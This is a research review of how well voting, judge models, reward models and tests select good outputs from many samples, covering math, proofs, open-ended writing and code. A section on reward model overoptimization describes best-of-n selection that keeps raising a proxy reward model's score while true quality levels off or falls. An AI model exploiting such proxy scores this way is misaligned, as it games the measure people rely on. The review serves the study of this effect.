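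On GPQA the extra calls did help. With nine calls instead of one, the judge accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points with 4 samples, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. Tests on math alone would have made repeated judging look useless.

Weaver, a score that combines many imperfect verifiers, selected answers better than judges did on math but worse on science. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy, depending on the number of samples, which was 5 to 12 points above the roughly 81% from selection by judges. On GPQA it gave only about 43%, which was 3 to 6 points below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call. Much of the drop from around 90% to 43% reflects how hard GPQA is for this model, so the comparison with judges is fairer because both methods chose from the same samples.

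A verifier's error rates also depend on which model wrote the answers. At a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong MATH-500 answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version. The difference disappeared when Iyengar adjusted the passing score for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Error rates also vary from question to question. A calculation that used one average pair of error rates for all of GPQA predicted that nine judge calls would add 10.0 points with 64 samples, about twice the actual gain.

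### Math-trained verifiers in other subjects

GPQA differs from MATH-500 in both subject and answer format. Comparing subjects within a single multiple-choice test separates the effect of subject from that of format. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with MMLU-Pro, which has questions in 14 subjects. They sampled 16 solutions to each question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used process reward models, which score every step of a solution instead of just its result. They weighted each solution's vote by its lowest step score. The table shows how many points two math-trained reward models added to plain majority voting.

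| Subject | Majority voting | Added by Math-Shepherd | Added by Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 62.4% | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| History | 49.2% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| All except math | 56.6% | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The better of the two added 4.8 points in math and 0.7 on average elsewhere. The gain was smaller in physics and chemistry, which involve a lot of calculation, and almost zero in history and philosophy. Each subject has at most 150 questions, so differences of less than a point could easily be due to chance. Voting left more errors in history and philosophy than in math, so a lack of room for improvement cannot explain the pattern.

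This supports the hypothesis for a verifier trained only on math, but the next experiment shows that the limit comes largely from the training data. Zeng and colleagues trained a verifier further on about 84,000 solutions from all the MMLU-Pro subjects, using questions that were not in the test. It beat the math-trained verifiers in every subject. In law it improved on majority voting by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen verifier. To rule out that the verifier had merely learned the exam's format, they trained two more versions on equal amounts of data, one from math questions alone and one from a random mix. The mixed version did better outside math and slightly better in math.

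Labeling the new training data still required an answer key. A larger Llama model, given the correct answer and definitions of good and bad steps in its instructions, marked the first bad step in each solution. In a small sample, human reviewers agreed with 83% of its judgments that a solution had no bad steps. When Zeng and colleagues removed the answer key and the definitions, agreement on those solutions fell to 7%. The method can therefore extend more easily to law exams, which have answer keys, than to legal advice. Zeng and colleagues leave open-ended problems to future work.

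### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even in mathematics, some tasks have no short answer. A student or a researcher may want a valid solution, and an answer key is an imperfect check of validity because flawed reasoning can still end in the right number.

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions whose final answers were correct. They counted a solution as flawed if it skipped essential steps or contained a serious error in logic, calculation or understanding. One model assumed three values of a function without justification, and another calculated ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318, when it is about 3.847. Both models still reached the correct final answer.

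Best-of-n raised accuracy whether solutions were graded by final answer alone or read in full, so some of the improvement was real. The gap between the two accuracy scores persisted as the number of samples grew. On harder tests, a larger share of the correct answers came from flawed solutions. Flawed solutions were also more common for the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B than for a math-specialized Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters, mainly because Llama skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

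Requiring valid reasoning lowered coverage more than it lowered best-of-n accuracy. On the AIME contest problems, the wide gap between the two shrank considerably when people graded the solutions. Some of the coverage that selection appears to miss therefore comes from correct answers reached through invalid reasoning, which no verifier should accept. Brown and colleagues found few such solutions on GSM8K, so the problem probably matters more on harder questions. The study did not include models that write long reasoning before they answer.

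More recent models have the same weakness to very different degrees. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) examined the proofs behind models' correct final answers to contest problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

### Selecting among written proofs

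Many competition problems ask only for a proof, so there are no short answers to vote on. If selection depended on short answers, it should fail on these problems. Dekoninck and colleagues tested this as part of a project that collected more than 5,000 proofs. Thirteen people with olympiad-level competition experience graded the proofs as correct or incorrect. When two graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time.

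For the selection experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of a set of hard problems and then chose among them itself. The researchers compared four ways of choosing:

- The model labels each proof correct or incorrect, and the system submits any that it labels correct.
- The model gives each proof a score from 0 to 7, and the system submits the highest.
- The model compares proofs in pairs in a knockout tournament, which takes seven comparisons for eight proofs.
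- The model compares proofs over many more pairings, and the system computes a rating for each proof from its wins and losses, much as in chess.

A single attempt produced a correct proof 26% of the time. Labeling or scoring the proofs individually raised this to about 36%, and the rating method raised it to 47%. The knockout came within about three percentage points of the rating method with far fewer comparisons. Individual labels and scores stopped helping after about five proofs, while pairwise comparison was still improving results at eight.

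These gains are strong evidence that selection can work without a short answer. Going from 26% to 47% correct removes 28% of the errors. Forty votes removed 41% of PaLM's errors on GSM8K and 8% on CommonsenseQA, so by this measure selecting among eight proofs falls well within the range for tasks with short answers. The exact figures are uncertain because human graders marked all eight proofs for only 60 problems, but the rating method also gained 17 points on a larger set of 134.

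The formula for the precision ceiling can be far off when it is applied to averages. In a separate test, o4-mini judged its own proofs correctly 81.3% of the time. If its error rate were the same on right and wrong proofs, and every problem were equally hard, labeling eight proofs would give nearly 60% accuracy. The actual accuracy was about 36%, probably because the model could not prove some of the problems in eight attempts and judged less reliably on the hardest ones.

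A different judge might have chosen better. In the same test, o4-mini was right about other models' proofs between 83.1% and 86.9% of the time, more often than about its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were also worst at judging their own work, although a Qwen model was not. The best judge, GPT-5, agreed with the human grades 89.3% of the time in a single pass, about as often as human graders agreed with each other. Written proofs have a fairly clear standard of correctness, so they may be easier to judge than essays.

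An exact check would remove the need for a judge, but in 2025 models solved far fewer problems when they had to write formal proofs. On problems from the Putnam, an American university competition, the best openly available model for writing formal proofs solved less than 19%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in ordinary language, solved nearly 83% of the subset that Dekoninck and colleagues graded. Seed-Prover, a more elaborate system that worked in Lean over many steps, had already reached 50%.

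## How much do voting and reranking gain on open-ended writing?

A model chose well among its own proofs by comparing them in pairs, even though it had no matching answers to count. Unlike a proof, which is either valid or not, a story or a piece of advice can be better or worse in many ways, and competent readers often disagree about which of two is better. Researchers have tried three substitutes for counting answers in open-ended writing.

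One way to apply voting to open-ended writing is to show the model all its samples and ask it to pick the one most consistent with the rest. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method. In one of its examples, the answer is a list of names and no two sampled lists match, but the model picks the list whose names appear most often in the others.

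Another method is to group the samples by meaning. A separate model, called an embedder, turns each sample into a list of numbers, and samples with similar meanings get similar lists. A program then groups the samples whose lists are close together and submits the sample nearest the center of the largest group.

Both methods, like majority voting, select the most typical answer. On a math problem the typical answer is often correct, but the most typical of 40 stories may be only the most predictable. Best-of-n with a reward model can select an unusual text if the reward model's scores match what readers want.

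### Small models on three kinds of prompt

Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, compared math and open-ended text directly. Their 250 prompts fall into three groups:

- 120 open-ended prompts, such as brainstorming, creative writing and general questions, with no single correct answer.
- 80 long-form questions, which have a correct answer that takes a sentence or more to state. Of these, 76 come from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models give truthful answers.
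- 50 problems from MATH-500.

Three models with two to three billion parameters wrote 64 answers to each prompt. The voting method grouped the texts by meaning, except in math, where it compared only the final answers and was as accurate as an ordinary majority vote. GPT-4o-mini, which took no part in the selection, scored the texts from 1 to 10. The table shows averages over two runs.

| Model | Open-ended: single answer | Open-ended: voting | Long-form: single answer | Long-form: voting | Math: single answer | Math: voting |
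|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.62 | 7.91 | 6.36 | 6.56 | 59% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.83 | 8.12 | 5.79 | 5.92 | 23% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.92 | 8.10 | 6.21 | 6.54 | 19% | 29% |

Voting added 10 to 29 percentage points on math and at most 0.30 points out of ten on open-ended text. These figures overstate the gains from voting, because each uses whichever number of samples between 1 and 64 gave the best result. A single sample is one of the options, so the gain cannot be negative.

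In one run with the Qwen model, voting among 64 open-ended answers added 0.24 points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.44). With fewer samples, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Asking the model to pick its most consistent answer added 0.33 points with 8 samples and nothing with 64. On the long-form questions, voting among 32 answers added 0.17 points, but the interval ran from −0.26 to 0.60, so the test could have missed a modest benefit.

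The math gains are also rough estimates, since they come from only 50 problems. On 200 problems, voting among 32 answers raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 59% to 67.5%, with an interval of 4 to 13 points for the gain.

### Why there was little to choose between

Ahmed and Elafifi grouped sampled answers by meaning and found that, on the median open-ended prompt, 97% fell into one group, so almost any selection by agreement would have returned much the same text. For example, when asked "Should I buy a horse?", the Qwen model opened all 64 of its answers in the same way and varied only the factors it listed. Choosing the text closest to all the others, without grouping, made no difference.

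They attribute the similarity to instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests instead of merely continuing text. Before this training, only 38% of the same Qwen model's samples fell into the largest group. Samples from a tuned version with 7 billion parameters varied as little as those from the smaller one, though this was tested on only 20 prompts.

The size of the drop in variety is uncertain. Ahmed and Elafifi say they drew eight samples per prompt for this comparison. Shares of eight samples come in steps of 12.5%, so 38% fits three out of eight, but a median of 97% looks more like 62 out of 64. On a separate set of 40 prompts, the shares were 100% after tuning and 75% before, a smaller difference in the same direction. The grouping also treats answers that share a template as alike even if their content differs.

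Even if a lack of variety is the problem, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 did not help. The higher temperature made the model choose less probable tokens more often, which made the samples more varied but lowered the quality of a single answer by 0.81 points. Voting recovered only 0.17 points of that loss, leaving the result 0.64 points below a single answer at the normal temperature of 1.0.

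Voting raised the untuned model's score from 5.53 to 6.20, still well below the 7.75 that the tuned model scored with a single answer. The gain was more than twice the largest gain for a tuned model, which fits the idea that voting needs varied answers. Some of the gap between the two models may come from presentation, because the untuned model answered without the usual chat format.

These results come from models far smaller than the ones most people use for writing. One judge model produced the main scores, and all the open-ended prompts came from one collection, Dolly-15k. The two authors rated 100 answers without seeing the judge's scores, and their rankings agreed well with the judge's. However, those answers ranged from poor to excellent, so the check doesn't show that the judge can tell apart 64 similar answers.

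The experiment also tested only selection by agreement, except for choosing the longest answer, which didn't help. Even if nearly all the answers about the horse make the same points, one may make them much better than the rest, and voting can't identify it. Ahmed and Elafifi scored only the answers their methods selected, so their results don't show how much using a good reward model could have improved the selection.

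### One method on math, code, summaries and factual questions

Chen and colleagues tested choosing answers by consistency on more kinds of tasks, with two larger models, Google's PaLM 2-L and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each model wrote eight answers and picked the most consistent one. The table compares that pick with a random one of the eight and with greedy decoding, which builds a single answer from the most probable token at each step.

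| Task | Measure | Model | Greedy | Random pick | Most consistent | Gain over greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | accuracy | PaLM 2-L | 85.7 | 82.9 | 90.2 | +4.5 |
| GSM8K | accuracy | GPT-3.5 | 73.4 | 68.5 | 77.8 | +4.4 |
| MATH | accuracy | PaLM 2-L | 30.8 | 28.0 | 37.4 | +6.6 |
| MATH | accuracy | GPT-3.5 | 33.2 | 26.3 | 38.1 | +4.9 |
| BIRD-SQL (database queries) | accuracy | GPT-3.5 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 45.5 | +3.1 |
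| ARCADE (data-science code) | accuracy | GPT-3.5 | 26.0 | 26.8 | 30.1 | +4.1 |
| TruthfulQA | truthful answers | PaLM 2-L | 62.1 | 62.9 | 67.7 | +5.6 |
| TruthfulQA | truthful answers | GPT-3.5 | 79.8 | 80.6 | 82.5 | +2.7 |
| TruthfulQA | informative answers | PaLM 2-L | 95.1 | 94.6 | 99.0 | +3.9 |
| TruthfulQA | informative answers | GPT-3.5 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.6 | −0.1 |
| GovReport (summaries of government reports) | word overlap | PaLM 2-L | 38.8 | 38.5 | 40.2 | +1.4 |
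| SummScreen (summaries of TV episodes) | word overlap | PaLM 2-L | 30.6 | 30.2 | 31.7 | +1.1 |

With PaLM 2-L, truthfulness on TruthfulQA rose by 5.6 points, compared with 4.5 points on GSM8K. TruthfulQA answers are free text, so this counts against the hypothesis. With GPT-3.5, however, the gain was larger on GSM8K (4.4 points, against 2.7 on TruthfulQA).

The comparison also depends on the baseline. PaLM 2-L gained 7.3 points on GSM8K and 4.8 on TruthfulQA over a random pick. On math, these models score several points lower with random sampling than with greedy decoding, so selection has to make up that loss before it shows any gain over greedy decoding. Random sampling doesn't lower their scores on TruthfulQA. The gain over greedy decoding is more useful for deciding whether to pay for eight samples, while the gain over a random pick better measures the selection itself.

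TruthfulQA scores reflect whether an answer is true and informative much more than how well it is written. Like the proof experiment, the TruthfulQA result shows that selection can work without a short answer when there is a fact to get right. Ahmed and Elafifi found no measurable gain on questions from the same set, but they used much smaller models and fewer than a tenth as many questions, so the two results are compatible.

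Chen and colleagues got larger gains on summaries when they asked the model to pick the most detailed one instead of the most consistent. The gain over greedy decoding rose from 1.4 to 3.6 points on GovReport and from 1.1 to 2.4 on SummScreen. More samples kept helping on TruthfulQA, but accuracy on GSM8K fell when the model had 16 answers to compare instead of 8.

Later tests are similarly mixed. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to pick the most consistent of five answers. Compared with picking at random, this raised the scores of Llama's own answers by 6.1 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 on DROP, a reading-comprehension test with short answers. When the same Llama model picked among GPT-4o's answers, the MATH-500 score rose by only 1.8 points.

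*Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) tests a method that groups samples by meaning, using 8-billion-parameter models and up to 256 samples. Compared with picking a sample at random, the method gained up to 17 points on MATH-500, up to 4 points on short programming problems and about 1 point in word overlap on news summaries.

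### Points that measure different things

The gains of 17 points on math and 1 on summaries can't be compared directly because the units differ. A gain of one accuracy point means one more correct answer per hundred tasks. The summary score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words a summary shares with one that a person wrote, so a better summary in different words can score lower. Ontalvilla and colleagues warn that such measures may give too little credit to paraphrases. But a measure that compares meanings instead of words showed almost no benefit in Chen and colleagues' summaries, rising by 0.1 on GovReport and falling by 0.4 on SummScreen.

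Gains in a judge model's scores are even harder to interpret, because an average gain of 0.3 points could mean that three answers in ten improved by one point or that one in ten improved by three.

Dividing each gain by the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how widely they vary, allows a rough comparison. The judge scores in Ahmed and Elafifi have a standard deviation of 2.37, so the gain of 0.24 on open-ended text is about 0.10 standard deviations. On the 200 math problems, each answer scores 0 or 1 and 59% are right, which gives a standard deviation of √(0.59 × 0.41), or 0.49. The gain of 8.5 percentage points is about 0.17 standard deviations. By this measure, voting still helped more on math, but by less than a factor of two. Both gains have wide margins of error, so the true ratio could be quite different.

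A more meaningful measure for writing is how often readers prefer the selected text to an ordinary sample. If they choose each equally often, selection has produced no gain.

### Reward models for writing

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, asked professional writers to judge the results of reranking. The researchers trained their reward model on about 1,000 paragraphs written by a language model and edited by expert writers, treating the edited version as the better one. For the test, GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 100 short drafts of fiction, nonfiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same models trained to edit produced 20 revisions of each draft. The reward model scored the revisions, and the researchers discarded any that scored below the draft.

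Nine professional writers then ranked three texts for each draft without being told which was which. The average rank (1 is best) was 2.26 for the original draft, 2.09 for a random revision and 1.58 for the revision the reward model scored highest. Choosing the top-scoring revision instead of a random one therefore improved the average rank by 0.51, three times the 0.17 improvement from the original draft to a random revision. The reward model may contribute more than this, because the random revision was picked only after the model had removed those it rated worst.

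This is good evidence that reranking can improve prose even where voting adds little. The gain depends heavily on how much the samples differ. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts only 55% of the time when their reward model scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when the scores differed by more than three points.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect for stories. The researchers trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum, using readers' upvotes to decide which story in each pair was better. The best reward model matched the upvotes on 78% of new pairs, compared with 73% for the best judge model. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked 46 people to compare the highest-scoring story with the lowest-scoring one. People chose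 the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41%.

Comparing the best of 64 stories with the worst likely overstates the benefit of reranking, because the alternative in practice is an ordinary story, which is probably better than the worst of 64. The reward model may have done worse on the generated stories than on the Reddit pairs because the generated stories were more alike, or because it was trained only on human-written stories.

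Reward models that do well on general tests can be close to useless for judging style. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance Seed and the research group M-A-P, presents 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The texts in each pair are similar in length and free of factual and serious grammatical errors, so they differ mainly in creativity, style or emotional effect. Four standard reward models agreed with trained human raters 52.7% of the time on average, and 14 judge models 53.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Using such a model to choose the best of n responses is therefore little better than choosing at random.

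One reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict reached 81.8% on the English pairs. Two others of the same type reached 56.8% and 62.5%, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the first model's accuracy. In LitBench, writing out reasoning lowered the accuracy of trained reward models from as high as 78% to 72%.

Newer reward models still often disagree with people about writing. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six publicly available models, which agreed with human preferences 57% to 70% of the time on LitBench and 53% to 59% on a second set of writing comparisons judged by ordinary users. The highest score on RM-Bench, a general test for reward models, was 83%, though one model did better on LitBench (70%) than on RM-Bench (57%). Li and colleagues then trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which included people's written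 explanations of their preferences. Its agreement on the user-judged set rose from 60% to 65%.

Text length doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) reports that some language models judge long mathematical answers with over 90% accuracy. Writing isn't always the hardest category, either. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests whether reward models can adapt to different people's preferences, standard reward models picked the preferred response from several candidates 45% of the time for writing, 42% for reasoning tasks and 56% for ordinary chat.

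### When a longer search makes the choice worse

Best-of-n can start to pick worse texts when it has too many samples to choose from, just as it started to pick worse math solutions for Cobbe and colleagues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human readers and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then selected texts with a small model and measured the quality of those texts with the large one. As the number of samples grew, quality rose at first and then leveled off or fell, even though the small model's scores kept rising.

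They described the strength of the selection by how far it shifts the submitted texts away from the language model's usual output. For best-of-n this is

K = log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. In the early phase the gain in quality grows roughly with the square root of K. K is 3.2 for 64 samples and 8.0 for 8,192. Taking 128 times as many samples would therefore raise the gain by only about 60%, even if quality never began to fall. Larger language models also gained less from selection than smaller ones, so the benefit measured on a small model may overstate what a large one would get.

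The amount of preference data sets a further limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each prompt. They derived, and confirmed in the experiment, that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, further sampling no longer helps and may do harm. In the simplest form of this rule, having 500 times as much data raises the limit by about 40%.

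Their prompts included code and mathematics, so this problem extends beyond writing. But reliable labels are easier to get in math, because answer keys provide them. For writing, Chakrabarty and colleagues had only about 1,000 paragraphs, which experts had edited by hand. Fein and colleagues got their much larger set by treating upvotes as a sign of quality, although people also upvote for other reasons.

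### Reports, slides and spreadsheets

Most paid writing is neither fiction nor chat. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test built at OpenAI, uses tasks that professionals in 44 occupations drew from their work, such as preparing reports, presentations and spreadsheets. Other experts in each field compared the models' output with a professional's version without being told which was which.

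Patwardhan and colleagues tried best-of-4 on these tasks, with GPT-5 writing four versions and choosing among them. At the same time, they gave it a new prompt that told it to check its files carefully, and they improved the software around it. Experts' preference for its work rose by five percentage points. The researchers credit the prompt and give no separate figure for best-of-4, so the trial shows that the method is practical for such documents but not how much it adds. Some of the improvement was in appearance. Stray black squares, which had affected more than half of the PDF files, disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

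Even a perfect scorer could not satisfy every reader of such documents, because experts agreed with one another on only 71% of comparisons. The graders of the written proofs had agreed on about 90%. An automatic grader that OpenAI trained for the test, different from the GPT-5 judge in the best-of-4 trial, agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

A professional could also select an answer by reading each attempt and asking for another until one is good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long this would take, using the average times an expert needed to review a result (109 minutes) and to do the task alone (404 minutes). GPT-5's version beat the professional's 39% of the time. If every attempt had that chance of being good enough, the expert would finish in about 290 minutes on average, 1.4 times as fast as working alone. With GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of the time, the process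 would take more than twice as long as working alone. The GPT-5 estimate may be too favorable because it assumes the same chance of success on every task, and the model may fail at some tasks however often it tries.

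## How much is lost in coding when there are no reliable tests?

Like a report, a computer program is long, and two correct programs seldom match line for line. But researchers can run a program to see what it does, so they can keep a coding task the same and vary the evidence available for choosing among programs, from a full set of tests to none. The rise from 15.9% to 56% on SWE-bench Lite depended on the full tests.

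One way to measure the loss is to ask how much of the gap between single-attempt accuracy and coverage a selector recovers:

share recovered = (accuracy after selection − single-attempt accuracy) / (coverage − single-attempt accuracy)

We can measure a selection method by how much it recovers of the gap between picking a sample at random (0%) and finding a correct answer whenever there is one (100%). With 100 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, voting and reward models recovered only about a quarter of this gap, so selection for code without tests would need to recover about that much to match math.

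### Codex with and without tests

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, a family of OpenAI models trained on public code. They tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems they wrote themselves. Each problem describes a short Python function and comes with unit tests, 7.7 on average.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" compared two ways of choosing among 100 programs written by Codex. The first submitted a program that passed the tests, which by definition gives the same result as coverage. The second used only the probabilities that Codex had computed while writing, and submitted the program with the highest average log probability per token.

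A second set of problems, APPS, allowed a method of choosing that falls between these extremes. Each APPS problem includes three sample inputs with their correct outputs. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 programs per problem, discarded those that failed any of the three examples and picked one of the rest. They then graded it on the full set of tests.

| Evidence for selection | Problems | Single attempt | Coverage | After selection | Share recovered |
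|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the tests | HumanEval | 37.7% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Three examples | APPS, introductory | 4.1% | 25.0% | 22.8% | 89% |
| Three examples | APPS, interview level | 0.1% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 70% |
| Three examples | APPS, competition level | 0.02% | 3.2% | 3.0% | 94% |
| The model's own probabilities | HumanEval | 37.7% | 77.5% | 44.5% | 17% |

Checking programs against three examples recovered most of the gap, even though Codex solved few of these problems. A wrong program seldom prints the right output three times. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs on CodeContests and found much the same. No wrong programs passed the public examples on most problems, although many passed on a few problems.

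The 17% for the model's own probabilities may be too low. Ranking samples by these probabilities gained an average of 11.6 points over a random pick from the same samples, compared with 6.8 points in the table. The results also depend on how the logarithms of the probabilities are combined, as summing them instead of averaging them could do slightly worse than a random pick.

Later methods that run no code have improved on this ranking. *Lightweight reranking for language model generations* (2023) favored programs that share many words with the other samples. On HumanEval, this slightly raised one Codex model's mean reciprocal rank, from 0.604 to 0.633, where a program set scores 1 if the top-ranked program is correct and ½ if the first correct program is ranked second. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) ranked programs by signals inside the model and beat single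 attempts, even for a Qwen model that already solved 85.1% of HumanEval. Asking the models to reflect on their own programs often did worse than picking one at random.

### Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong

Even the full HumanEval tests can pass incorrect programs. One problem asks for a function that keeps only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program did this but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

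*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how much such errors matter. The study used the original tests of HumanEval and of MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks, to accept or reject programs, then graded the accepted programs with much larger sets of tests.

Suppose a weak model keeps writing programs until one passes the original tests. However many attempts it makes, its accuracy cannot exceed the chance that a passing program is correct, which is the precision ceiling averaged over tasks. A single attempt by a strong model therefore stays ahead if

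P(strong model's program is correct) > P(weak model's program is correct, given that it passes)

Stroebl and colleagues found several models for which this condition held against GPT-4o. These models could not have matched GPT-4o with those tests, no matter how many times they were resampled. Grading with the original tests would have hidden the problem, because every passing program would have counted as correct.

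They also found that programs that pass the tests are more often wrong when a weaker model wrote them. By contrast, Iyengar found that the false acceptance rate on HumanEval, which is the share of wrong programs that pass, is higher for stronger models. It rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, probably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler.

Both can be true because a weak model writes many more wrong programs than a strong one. In an example with assumed accuracies, the weak model is right 5% of the time and the strong model 85%. If 1.5% of the weak model's wrong programs pass, about 22% of its passing programs are wrong. If 31% of the strong model's wrong programs pass, only about 5% of its passing programs are wrong.

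### When another attempt does more harm than good

Under this procedure, further attempts can hurt only if a wrong program is worse than no program. This can happen in practice, since the harm from a hidden bug can exceed the benefit of a working program. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed, and counted zero if nothing passed.

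A model of Llama 3.1 8B's performance on HumanEval shows why the best number of attempts can be small. In it, an attempt is right 87% of the time on the easy 58% of problems and 13% of the time on the hard 42%. The tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of the wrong ones, and the system stops at the first program that passes. The table gives the chance of each outcome across all problems, including those where an earlier attempt has already passed.

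| Attempt | Correct program passes | Wrong program passes | Worth making if a wrong program costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.7 |

The first attempt solves most of the easy problems, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones, where a program that passes the tests is wrong more often than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts.

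In the experiments, with a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models. Across all the conditions it was often below ten, but with low penalties it was much higher for some models, including Code Llama. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

The study used tests written by people, so it doesn't show what would happen with model-written tests, which can also reject correct programs.

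### Grouping programs by output

A developer who has no tests can still run the programs a model writes. One HumanEval problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting positions from zero. Suppose the model writes five programs and the developer runs them all on the list 3, 4, 6, 9, 7. Three programs return 10. One ignores the positions and returns 19, and another counts positions from one and returns 9.

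The outputs can now serve as short answers in a majority vote, and 10 wins even if nobody has worked out the correct result. In practice, a system would run the programs on many inputs, group the programs that give the same output on every input, and submit one from the largest group. A model can supply the inputs, which is easier than writing tests because a test also needs the correct output.

This gives code much of what makes voting work on math problems, but as in math, voting picks a wrong answer when most programs misread the problem in the same way.

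Correct programs can also disagree when the description is vague. Stroebl and colleagues mention a problem where some programs report an error for an empty list, while the tests require them to return an empty list. Running the programs on an empty list would put those that report an error in a different group from those that return an empty list.

Grouping by output suits small functions that turn an input into a value. It is harder to apply to a change in a large project, because the change may affect a web page, a database or the behavior of other code. For database queries and data-science code, reading eight samples and picking the most consistent one had already raised GPT-3.5's score by three to four points.

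### Tests that a model writes

Most work on large projects uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported faults ("issues") that human reviewers judged solvable. Hidden tests grade each patch, the edits a model submits.

*CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes its own tests. For each issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet first writes a script that tries to reproduce the fault. It then writes a patch, runs the script before and after applying the patch, and revises both the patch and the script. Ten such runs produce ten patches and ten scripts.

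The system runs every script on every patch and keeps the three patches that pass the most scripts. Claude then writes further tests to tell these three apart and uses the results to choose one. Asking Claude to choose by reading the unfiltered patches did worse than counting passed scripts.

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh et al., 2025) compared ways of selecting among 26 attempts from a 32-billion-parameter model, with and without running code. One method ran the project's existing tests along with tests written by a model. Another used a model trained to estimate whether an attempt had succeeded from the patch and a record of the whole session, including the first model's comments and the output of its commands. A second version of this scoring model read only the patch. The paper also evaluated the tests and the scoring model in combination.

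| Evidence for selection | Source | Single attempt | Coverage | After selection | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written tests, then a model that can write more | Ehrlich and colleagues | 45.8% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 48% |
| Model-written and existing tests, plus a scoring model | Jain and colleagues | 34.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 55% |
| Model-written and existing tests | Same | 34.4% | 64.4% | 43.7% | 31% |
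| Scoring model reading the patch and session | Same | 34.4% | 64.4% | 42.8% | 28% |
| Scoring model reading only the patch | Same | 34.4% | 64.4% | 37.6% | 11% |

The best systems recovered about half the gap. Tests alone or the scoring model alone recovered about 30% of it, slightly more than voting and reward models recovered on MATH with a different model.

The whole run of the CodeMonkeys system cost about $2,300, or $4.60 per issue, and selection accounted for less than 6% of that. Jain and colleagues found that writing more tests could be a better use of computation than writing more patches. Going from 16 to 21 patches raised accuracy from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more rounds of test writing raised it to 49.3%.

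The model-written tests had two main faults. Many did not reproduce the reported problem, and many had bugs that made them fail even on the correct patch. On most issues, fewer than a fifth of the tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked wrong ones. On a few issues, up to a tenth of the tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

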